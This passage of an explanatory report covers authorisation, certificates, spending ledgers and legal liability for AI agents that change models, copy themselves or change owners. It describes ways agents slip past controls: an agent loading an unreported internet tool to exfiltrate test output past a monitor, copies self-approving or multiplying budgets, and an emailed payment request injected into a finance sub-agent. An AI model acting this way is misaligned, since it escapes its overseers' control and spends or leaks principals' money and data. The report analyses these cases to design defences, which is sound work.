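Zhang and Zhang prove a result they call non-amplification: however often the agent changes, its effects stay within what the user granted. The core of the proof is one line. For every action the monitor lets through,

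actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ *B*

where ⊆ means that everything in one set is also in the next. The monitor checks that the request lies within the active authority, and the overlap rule keeps the active authority within *B*. That the actual effects go no further than the request is an assumption.

The theorem also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that no sub-agent receives more authority than the agent that created it, and that the agent can't tamper with the monitor. A more detailed version also requires each action to fall under a single grant. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow permissions to justify an action that neither allows.

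The hardest condition to meet in practice is probably that the monitor must not underestimate what the agent can do. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent may edit code and run tests but has no internet access. Its software then loads a tool that can reach the internet, without notifying the monitor. The agent runs a permitted test and uses the new tool to send the output to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request to run a local test and allows it, however many times the agent repeats it.

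Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers each effect separately, so an agent with permission to read a secret file and permission to send emails could still leak the secret. The theorem also doesn't address whether an action is what the user wanted, so the fraudulent payment of 18 March could satisfy it.

The list of permitted changes can let through changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, adding a software component and editing a setting might both be on the list, and together they might open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang describe this as the main problem their model leaves open. They also haven't measured how often agents change under a live grant, or how often a monitor would stop an agent needlessly.

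### Certificates tied to a model and its tools

A bank can't apply any of these rules unless it notices that the agent has changed, and it can't tell this from an ordinary certificate, which stays valid whatever tools the agent acquires. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a certificate for writing and testing code and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou says its credentials would remain valid under existing systems.

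The paper, from March 2026, proposes a certificate bound to the agent's capabilities, which here simply means its model and the tools it can use. The certificate names the model's provider, the model and the version. It also contains a hash of the tool list, a short code computed from the list that changes if anyone alters the list in any way. Each entry gives a tool's name, version and permissions, and a hash of its code. When the agent asks for access to something, the service checks the certificate in four steps:

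1. It follows the signatures from the agent's certificate back to an issuer it trusts, and checks that no certificate on the way gives more authority than the one above it.
2. It computes the hash of the tools the agent has now and compares it with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate allows access to something this sensitive.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

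The service refuses access if any step fails. In Zhou's tests, verifying a certificate took about a tenth of a millisecond. Zhou also staged seven attacks on a group of five agents. The full system, which adds a tamper-evident log and other checks, detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. In one attack, an agent with a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 was running Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the mismatch. These results are encouraging, but Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence.

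If the firm's bank had required such a certificate, someone should have had to sign a new one when the model was replaced on 10 March. The investigator would then have had a dated record of who accepted the new model.

This works only if the new model gets a new version name. Firms often use a model over the internet and can't inspect it. If the developer changes the model but keeps the name, the certificate stays valid. Zhou acknowledges a similar gap for tools whose code is secret. The hash can cover only their public description, so the provider can rewrite the tool without changing the hash. A substituted model can also go undetected unless someone runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs.

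The hash excludes memory by design, because memory can change with every conversation and a certificate that covered it would constantly expire. But memory can affect what an agent does as much as its tools do. In Tallam's experiment, the memories alone preserved most of a change in an agent's style. If the purchasing agent stored a note that one supplier's invoices need no checking, its certificate would still pass all four steps.

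A hash can also be too strict, because fixing a fault in a tool changes the hash just as adding a dangerous tool does. Zhou suggests letting a certificate cover a range of versions, such as every 2.x release of a search tool. The agent can then keep working through minor updates, but the issuer is approving releases before they are written.

### Copying an agent without copying its budget

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) start with an agent that is authorised to spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor passes every test on its own, so each receives the full limit, and together they can spend 200 units.

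Suppose the purchasing agent has spent €3,000 of its €10,000 when the operator retires it and starts two copies in its place. How much money is at risk depends on what the copies receive:

| What each copy receives | Already spent | Each copy can spend | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh grant | €3,000 | €10,000 | €23,000 |
| The whole remainder | €3,000 | €7,000 | €17,000 |
| Half of the remainder | €3,000 | €3,500 | €10,000 |

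With ten copies, the total would be €103,000 if each received a fresh grant and €73,000 if each inherited the whole remainder. Dividing the remainder among the copies would still keep the total at €10,000, the only figure the firm agreed to. An operator can easily give every copy the whole remainder by mistake, because this happens whenever an agent is copied together with its stored balance.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep the balance outside the agent, in a ledger. The ledger treats every version and every copy as a separate *generation*, with its own identity and its own allotment, and enforces a rule over the life of the grant:

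spent so far + what all active generations may still spend ≤ the original grant

When an operator replaces an agent, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step. If these were two steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to pay. For copying, the ledger likewise retires the original and activates the copies in a single step. The copies' shares can't add up to more than the original had left.

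Copying an agent can also undermine a rule that two agents must approve a payment, because the agent and its copy might supply both approvals. Copies can also combine permissions that were safe apart. For example, one might be able to read customer data and the other to send files outside the company. Zhu and Wang deal with this by requiring one generation's own grant to cover the whole action, including the data and the destination.

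Dividing a budget can block legitimate payments. With €3,500 each, neither copy could have made one of €4,000, although the two had €7,000 between them. The protocol has no way to merge copies and pool their money again, so the firm would have to end both and issue a new grant. An operator that runs thousands of short-lived copies might have much of its budget stuck in copies that don't need it. This drawback seems acceptable for the sake of spending limits, but operators will be tempted to avoid it by setting the original limit too high.

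### Why a restored version needs a new identity

An operator usually rolls an agent back because an update has gone wrong. If the purchasing agent had behaved strangely after 10 March, the operator might have restored the 1 March version, which had spent nothing. If the backup included the agent's balance, the restored agent would have €10,000 to spend again, and the operator could refill the budget at will by repeating the rollback. The agent might also regain permissions that the firm had withdrawn since 1 March.

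Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating the restored version as a new generation. The ledger computes the new generation's identifier from the agent's contents, its predecessor, the grant and a serial number it never reuses. The files may be identical to those of 1 March, but the identifier is different, so approvals issued to the old version don't apply. The restored version needs a new approval and can receive no more than the version it replaces had left, which is at most €7,000 after €3,000 of spending.

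Giving the restored version a new identifier also helps an investigator tell whether a recorded payment dates from before the update or after the rollback. The difference matters because whoever decided to restore the old version may have to explain why. The restored agent can need a new permission even if it is still the same agent for the purposes of blame, as it is on most of the definitions in the previous section.

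Rolling back doesn't get around a revocation either. If the firm revokes a version because someone has tampered with it, the ledger also blocks every later version that derives its authority from that version, including a restored copy. To use the old files again, the operator needs an independent grant from an issuer not controlled by whoever proposed the agent. A similar rule stops an agent from approving its own successor. Zhu and Wang check who controls the approver, so an agent can't pass by creating a second account and approving itself from there.

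### How the rules performed in tests

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, of which it should have allowed 14 and refused 18. In 24 of them, they altered one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, its model or its rules for memory. The alteration was a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, an increase in authority or a weakening of the controls. The other eight cases included copying, rollback, self-approval and legitimate replacement. They also classified the cases under four simpler rules:

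| Rule | Cases decided correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever comes from a live session | 14 of 32 | Accepted all 18 violations |
| Refuse any changed agent | 18 of 32 | Refused all 14 acceptable cases |
| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 | Missed nine violations, including rollback |
| Check each new version against a ceiling | 29 of 32 | Missed copying and two violations involving earlier versions |
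| Full protocol | 32 of 32 | None |

Checking each version against a ceiling, which is close to what Zhang and Zhang propose, works well here but fails when versions have to be considered together. Refusing every changed agent is safe, but every update would then need a new grant, even one that only reduces the agent's authority.

They also interrupted the prototype at 16 points during a replacement. It recovered to the state before the replacement in 12 cases and to the state after it in four, leaving exactly one version active each time.

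These tests are small, and Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the correct answers and the protocol. The perfect score shows that the program does what they intended, but not how often real agents would have problems. The simpler rules are their own simplified versions of existing approaches, and they did not run anyone else's product. They also connected the prototype to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For each system, they used one real descendant or edit, then replayed the same 32 cases.

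The prototype leaves out several things that a real deployment would need. It doesn't verify who is sending a command or check digital signatures. Its description of an agent covers the rules for memory but has no field for the memories themselves. The general theory allows two active copies to hold the same type of permission, but the prototype doesn't, so it would not let two copies of the purchasing agent pay suppliers from €3,500 each.

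Most importantly, every payment has to go through the ledger. In the purchasing-agent example it doesn't, because the bank pays whenever the signature is valid. Two copies with the same key could therefore overspend unless the bank checked the ledger before paying.

### Would people tire of approving changes?

Agents change often, so if every change needs a new approval, people may start approving without reading. Approvals given this way are poor evidence that the principal agreed to the changes.

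*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a system that Kadaboina built at a consumer technology company. Whenever the terms of service changed, the system blocked users until they accepted the new version, and it recorded who had accepted which version and when. The median time people spent on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. This is one developer's account of one company, and someone authorising an agent to spend €10,000 might read more carefully than someone who wants to get back to an app. It is still a reason to be wary of relying on repeated approvals.

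Zhou's principle is that any change to an agent's capabilities requires explicit re-authorisation by a person or organisation. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that update weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. A computer could handle these easily, but if a person had to consider each one, a firm with fifty such agents would face 500 decisions a week. Automatic renewal and version ranges make this workload manageable mainly because people don't review most of the updates.

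Zhang and Zhang's answer is better. They would ask the principal again only about classes of change not accepted in advance, and they explicitly reject a new request after every model or prompt update. An agent can also lose authority without anyone's approval. They point to Progent, an existing system for restricting agents' tools, which already lets its policies narrow silently and asks for approval only when they widen.

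This would reduce the number of requests, but the principal has to write the list before knowing what the updates will be. A short list leads to many interruptions, and someone who is tired of them will be tempted to accept "any model update" next time. The classes are also broad, since a new model version could be a minor correction or the result of extensive retraining. Zhang and Zhang's answer is plausible but untested. They propose testing it by measuring how often harmless changes stop an agent and how often users have to approve it again.

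It would also help if a change did not have to stop all of an agent's work. Kadaboina proposes a system in which one agent records its consent to another's terms, clause by clause. If it disputes a clause, the other agent blocks only the functions that clause governs. The consent can also lapse automatically when the terms are revised or capabilities change. A firm could similarly authorise an agent to compare quotes and to make payments separately, so that the authorisation for quotes survived almost any update while the one for payments ended whenever the model changed. The firm would then have to decide whether to renew an authorisation only when money was at stake.

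### What developers and operators should do when a model changes

None of these arrangements works if the developer changes the model without telling anyone. Researchers, companies and government institutes drew up international guidance on managing agents after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The guidance asks model developers to supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and to announce material changes such as further training or an upgrade. These announcements should trigger *re-attestation*, in which someone confirms again what the agent is and what it can do.

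The guidance makes deployers, who are usually the operators, responsible for managing credentials and for re-attestation when an agent or its underlying model changes. It calls for organisations to have a clear policy on whether credentials expire, transfer or need a new authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. It also calls for checks on whether an agent has drifted from its approved state, and says these checks should not rely on the agent's own reports.

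The developer's announcement would partly fill the gap in certificates, because an operator that can't inspect a hosted model would at least learn that it had changed. But much depends on which changes count as material. The developer is best placed to know, yet may prefer not to alarm its customers. The guidance is also voluntary, and its drafters describe their findings as exploratory.

Operators would still have to decide what an agent may do between the announcement and the re-attestation. If the developer had announced the new model on 10 March and the operator had finished its checks on 19 March, the payment of 18 March would have fallen within that period. Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, the monitor would have blocked the payment unless the firm had agreed to new models in advance.

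## Who is legally responsible when the developer, operator or owner changes

Legal duties fall on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. When the model developer replaced the purchasing agent's model on 10 March, the firm, the operator and the developer remained the same legal persons, so each kept the duties it had before the change.

A change of party can do more damage. If another company buys the agent on 20 March, it may run the same software with the same memory and the same key, and yet owe the supplier nothing. The agent then carries on while the company that answers for its past does not. (The rules below come mostly from the United States and the European Union, and a real case would depend on which law governed it.)

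### Why software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" has an older legal meaning, which covers people such as a broker who signs a lease for a landlord. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the US rules, and courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A company can be a person in this sense, but a computer program can't, and the official commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

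In the purchasing-agent example, the operator is therefore the only possible legal agent. To decide whether it is one, courts look at how much control the firm actually has, even if the contract calls the operator an "independent contractor." The software's purchases can be valid even though it has no legal status, because nearly every US state has adopted a uniform statute under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

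The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the operator itself ran the two sub-agents that checked suppliers from 12 March, neither was a subagent in the legal sense, and the operator was using three tools instead of one. If it sent the checks to a verification company, that company could be a subagent, and the operator would be responsible to the firm if the company carelessly cleared a false supplier.

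Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a sub-agent is not responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. The supplier, as an outsider, might therefore be unable to sue the operator over the verification company's mistake, although the firm could. This does limited harm when the sub-agent is a person or company, because the supplier can sue the verification company itself. As Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains, an agent is always liable for its own torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and a sub-agent is also an agent. But if a court applied section 2351 by analogy to a software sub-agent, it would release the operator with nobody else to hold liable. Treating the software as the operator's instrument is safer, because its mistakes then count as the operator's own conduct.

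Several other rules depend on the agent having a mind. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and an agent owes the principal loyalty. These rules make sense for software only if one asks what the operator believed, knew or owed.

One of them is relevant to the replacement of 10 March. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer consent. An operator that learned of the new model would have had to consider whether the firm still wanted the agent to make payments. A list of permitted changes, of the kind Zhang and Zhang propose, would have settled this in advance. Without one, a court would have to reconstruct what the firm would have wanted, probably from evidence each side prepared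 after the loss.

### Authority that outlasts the permission

Suppose the firm tells the operator on 15 March to stop buying, but tells nobody else. On 16 March the agent orders paper from a supplier that has filled its orders for a year. The operator no longer has actual authority, yet the firm will probably have to pay for the paper.

This is because the operator still has *apparent authority*, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. According to the American Law Institute, apparent authority doesn't end just because actual authority does, but lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The rule puts the risk on the firm, which could have told its suppliers about a private instruction they could not otherwise have known of.

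Apparent authority suits software better than most of agency law does, because the test concerns what the third party believed. The Restatement describes this authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor". But an agent can't create it by announcing that it has it. The third party's belief has to come from something the principal said or did, such as registering the agent's public key with the firm's bank and asking the bank to honour the signature.

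The same rule matters after a sale. A new company that took over the agent on 20 March would not automatically have actual authority, because the firm had agreed to deal with the old operator. Suppliers who saw the same name and valid signature would have no reason to suspect a change. The firm could therefore owe money for orders placed by a company it had never chosen. The old operator might also be liable if it knew the buyer was still trading under its name. The Restatement makes a person who knows of a false impression of agency, and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, liable to someone who has justifiably relied on it.

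### What a sale does to the debt

In the example, the operator's owners sell the company on 20 March, two days after the payment and a month before anyone learns that it was fraudulent. The most natural reading is that they sold their shares. But people also talk of selling a company when they mean a merger or a sale of its assets, and the legal effects are different:

| Form of the sale | Who owes whatever the operator owed before the sale | Who probably has the agent's records |
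|---|---|---|
| Shares | The operator, which is still the same company | The operator |
| Merger | The company that survives the merger | The surviving company |
| Assets | The seller, unless an exception applies | The buyer, if the sale included the data |

After a sale of shares, the company still owes the supplier the money, even if the new owners never agreed to take on the claim. The new owners aren't personally liable. If the sale contract allows it, they can try to recover the money from the former owners, but this doesn't affect the supplier's claim against the company.

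A sale of assets is riskier for the supplier. Under US law, a company that buys another's assets usually does not take on the seller's liabilities. The reasoning is that the seller receives a fair price, which its creditors can pursue, and that few people would buy a struggling business if they had to pay for all its past mistakes. Courts generally recognise four exceptions.

The buyer is liable if it *assumed* the debt, which it can do expressly or by implication. A promise to pay "all customer and supplier claims" would probably cover the €4,000, but a promise limited to a list of known claims would not, because nobody knew about this one until 20 April. A *de facto merger* is a sale of assets that works like a merger. Typically, the seller's shareholders receive shares in the buyer instead of cash, the seller closes down, and the buyer carries on the business with the same managers and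 staff. *Mere continuation* means that the buyer is the seller under another name, usually with the same owners and directors. The buyer is also liable if the parties arranged the sale to *defraud* creditors, and a suspiciously low price is common evidence of this.

None of these exceptions depends on whether the software stays the same. An unrelated company could pay a fair price in cash for the purchasing agent, its memory, its key and its name, and run it with the same code. Most courts would not call this mere continuation, because they look for continuity in the company, especially in its ownership. Conversely, swapping an agent's model can completely change its behavior without changing who owes the debt.

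California and a few other states go further for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a faulty ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer kept making the same line of ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had virtually destroyed the man's remedy against the original maker and partly because the buyer was benefiting from that maker's goodwill. A similar argument would appeal to someone injured by an AI-controlled machine after such a sale. It is less likely to help a supplier that has lost money, because the exception grew out of strict liability for injuries from products. Many states reject the exception.

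A sale of assets can also separate the party that has to pay from the party that can explain what happened. The supplier would sue the seller, but the seller may have handed the agent's logs to the buyer, which doesn't owe the debt. US courts can order a company that is not a defendant to produce documents, but this helps only if the documents still exist, and a buyer that doesn't expect a lawsuit has little reason to keep them. The sale contract could require the buyer to preserve the old records and share them with anyone who has a claim against the seller.

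### When the company has dissolved

After selling its assets, the old operator might pay its debts, distribute the remaining money to its shareholders and dissolve. The supplier can still pursue its claim for a time. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, a dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years so that others can sue it. Creditors may also be able to recover money from the shareholders, within limits that depend on what each received. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states have followed, lets a dissolved company give known creditors a deadline of at least 120 days to submit claims. Under the current version, most unknown claims expire three years after the company publishes a notice.

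The supplier in the example came forward on 20 April, well within these periods. Someone who discovered after six years that an agent had been altering their accounts could be too late, even with perfect evidence. Even a claim made in time may hardly be worth pursuing. If the company had forty equal shareholders and the supplier could recover only a proportionate share from each, it would have to chase forty people for €100 each.

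The purchasing firm might dissolve instead of the operator. According to the American Law Institute, when a company begins a process that will end its existence, its agents generally lose their actual authority. But losing authority doesn't stop a program from running. If the agent kept ordering paper, suppliers might argue that it still had apparent authority. If they succeeded, they would have a valid claim against a company with no money. They might do better to sue the operator for leaving the agent running.

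### Updates and modifications under European product law

The EU rewrote its product liability rules partly in response to AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product and, according to the directive's introductory recitals, this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

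The rules cover products that reach the market from that date. The original text covered only products marketed after 9 December, while the old directive covers those marketed before it, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. Legislators closed this gap in May with the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), which moved the start one day earlier.

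An agent might organise a family's photographs well for a year, then delete them all after the developer of its underlying model releases an update. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or if it authorises or consents to another company's updates. If the agent's manufacturer had agreed to the new model, it could not defend itself by showing that the old one was safe.

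The family may also be able to claim against the model developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the companies must settle how to divide it between themselves. A contract can't take this right away from the family. The manufacturer also remains responsible if it designed the agent to learn and the agent learned to do something harmful. The European Union's recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

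Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the liability of a manufacturer. Product safety law may set the threshold for a substantial modification. Where it does not, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect.

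Continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification too. The law then treats the changed system as a new product from the moment of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. Few other rules anywhere tie a legal deadline to a change in the agent itself.

The directive is less clear about a buyer that takes over an existing agent and only maintains it. The original manufacturer has probably lost control once it can no longer supply or authorise updates, so it would be liable for defects that already existed but not for those the buyer introduces later. The buyer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent or markets it under its own name. The recitals suggest that a buyer making only small corrections is not liable as a modifier. However, a correction is itself software, so an injured person could argue that a faulty one is a defective product in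 its own right. Courts will have to decide whether this argument works.

The directive also helps people who can't examine how a product works. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal duty to log its operation. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its role in causing the damage, was likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

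The disclosure rule could fail to help a claimant after a sale of assets, because it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A seller that has handed over its logs may have nothing to disclose, and a court may be reluctant to hold that against the seller. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases.

Most importantly for the purchasing agent, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Its recitals expressly exclude purely financial loss. A supplier that is €4,000 short can't use the directive and would have to rely on national contract or tort law, which may have no comparable rules on updates or evidence. The family would also have no financial loss to claim for the photographs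 if it could restore them from a free backup.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do to make AI systems safe, and leaves compensation to other laws. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or as safety components in certain regulated products.

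Under *Article 25*, as the AI Act Service Desk presents it, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Buying office supplies is not a high-risk purpose, so Article 25 would not have applied to the purchasing agent in March. If the firm later set the agent to rank job applicants, the firm could become the provider and would then have to carry out the safety assessment the Act requires.

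The Act defines a substantial modification differently from the product liability directive, as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such a replacement. Schnurr notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write the assessment. The assessment works rather like a list of permitted changes, except that the provider writes it instead of the principal whose interests are at stake.

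When a new company becomes the provider, the original one loses that status for that system but has to help its successor. It must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where the successor needs these to meet its duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, added this list. It kept an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which could leave the new provider with all the duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

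The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until then, Article 25 is mainly a guide for companies' preparations.

A separate set of duties already covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside many agents. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes these as building blocks that become AI systems once someone adds components such as a user interface. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original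 figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ computing operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own data, uses far less than this. A company can thus change how a model behaves without becoming its provider, and Orrick, another law firm, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), points out that the guidelines don't state who must then make sure that the modification complies with the Act. As a result, perhaps nobody will update the model's documentation. (An operator that switches to a different model, rather than modifying one, doesn't become a model provider by doing so.)

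Article 25 is also hard to apply when an agent starts doing something new without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an AI office assistant with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates while doing another task. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that someone chose the new purpose. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 extend the high-risk category to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. This may settle whether the assistant is high-risk, but not necessarily who became its provider.

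It can also be unclear who is responsible when nobody has substantially modified a system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to watch for complications afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The second vendor has changed nothing, but its system now receives scores the vendor never tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

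### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer or operator that accepts all these rules therefore cannot defend itself in California by arguing that no human caused the harm because the AI made the decision.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to establish a claim under existing law, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was at fault. After the payment of 18 March, the operator could not plead that "the agent decided to pay", but it could argue that the model developer had replaced the model without warning. The statute also doesn't deal with sales. A company that acquired the agent on 20 March had not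 developed, modified or used it at the time of the payment, so it has a good defence that doesn't rely on the agent's autonomy.

No court decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle who is responsible for an agent's acts after a change of model or vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, comes fairly close. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software screened out older job applicants, among others, for many employers. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday itself had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a large group of applicants, and later included people whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after the lawsuit began. These were preliminary rulings about who could take part, and they did not establish that Workday was liable, but they suggest that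 a vendor can't easily keep a newly acquired tool out of a case just because it came from another company.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

One could argue that none of this requires new law, because a person or company chose to use each agent, and courts have long dealt with employees who disobey, machines that fail and businesses that change hands. This argument is convincing for a change of model and for many contracts. If the supplier delivered goods and the firm's €4,000 went to an impostor, the firm generally still owes the price, and the supplier doesn't have to know whether the new model, a sub-agent or a thief caused the loss.

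The clearest remaining gap in the law is that an unrelated buyer can take over an agent by buying assets and leave its past liabilities with the seller. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since the same rule applies to a buyer of delivery vans, and the seller still owes the debt. But a van's next accident usually has little to do with its previous owner, whereas an agent may carry a false supplier in its memory from one owner to the next. There is a good case for making the buyer responsible for checking what it has acquired, and ordinary negligence law may already do so for harm after the sale. The AI Act is also unclear about small modifications and systems that affect one another, but those uncertainties concern who must prevent harm more than who must pay for it.

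Missing proof is probably the more common problem. Once the firm has paid the supplier, it has to show what went wrong to recover the money from the operator or the model developer. If its contract makes the operator liable only for faults in the agent, the firm may recover its loss from the operator if the model was faulty but not if a key was stolen. The EU directive shows that legislators can ease this problem by making defendants lose if they fail to disclose evidence. They have not done so for business losses like this one, so the firm depends on what its contracts require the others to record and disclose.

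Better rules and records don't help against a defendant that has no money. The operator might be insolvent, or the seller might have distributed the sale proceeds and dissolved. The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose could have the same weakness if its owners put too little capital into it. The European Union's directive allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, where the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, but doesn't require them to. Insurance that continues to cover old claims after a sale or closure would be more dependable, and the firm could ask for it before authorising the agent to spend anything.

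## How capability systems pass authority to sub-agents

When the purchasing agent handed its supplier checks to two sub-agents on 12 March, the firm needed to limit what a faulty sub-agent could do with the firm's money and to be able to find out later who had given the sub-agent its authority. Computer scientists have worked on both problems since the 1960s, mostly for ordinary programs.

### Capabilities and access lists

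An access control list is a list, kept with a resource such as a file or a bank account, of who may use it and how. When a request arrives, the system checks whether the sender is on the list. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it, so the system doesn't have to look anyone up. (Zhou's certificates use "capabilities" in a different sense, for an agent's model and tools.)

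Access lists are awkward for sub-agents. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that whoever edits a list needs an up-to-date directory of every person or program that might appear on it, and that directory is hard to maintain when programs constantly start and stop. Administrators therefore tend to list people's accounts, and every program a person starts gets all of that person's power. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) gives the example of a solitaire game, which could do its user great harm if it went wrong.

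In a capability system, the purchasing agent could give each sub-agent a reference to the supplier register and nothing else. Passing on less authority than one holds is called *attenuation*.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could also tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes. In Miller, Yee and Shapiro's simplified version, a user who has no permission to write to the billing file gives its name, and the compiler overwrites the bills with debugging notes. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy* because it misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

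With capabilities, the user would have to hand over a capability for the debugging file instead of typing a name. The user has no capability for the billing file, so they cannot supply it as the debugging file.

AI agents make the problem worse because they take instructions from text that anyone can send them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the sub-agent pays. The payment service can check that the sub-agent's credential is valid, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

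Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy problem cannot arise if every component can use only the references it holds. This seems too strong for agents built on language models. If the finance sub-agent holds a capability to pay anyone, a planted instruction may still cause it to pay someone it shouldn't. Miller, Yee and Shapiro make a weaker claim, because they also expect a program to keep track of what each capability is for. A language model can't be relied on to do that, so it is safer to give the finance sub-agent a capability that can pay only one supplier.

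### Taking a capability back

Critics of capability systems long argued that nobody could revoke a capability or tell who had used it. Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed inability to revoke was even considered "proven".

The first complaint is that if Alice gives Bob a capability for Carol's supplier register, she can't reach into Bob's program and delete it. Redell published a solution in 1974, the *revocable forwarder*. Alice creates a small program that passes messages on to the register, together with a switch that turns it off. She gives Bob access to the forwarder and keeps the switch. When she turns the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer reaches the register. If Bob has shared it with Ted, Ted loses access too, even if Alice has never heard of him. Alice could also make the forwarder block certain requests, such as orders above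 €2,000.

In most capability systems, a capability is a reference inside a running system. A program can pass it only to programs it can already reach, and the reference can lead to an intermediary such as a forwarder. Miller, Yee and Shapiro think critics of these systems went wrong by picturing capabilities as keys, which their owner can copy for anyone and which open a lock with nothing in between.

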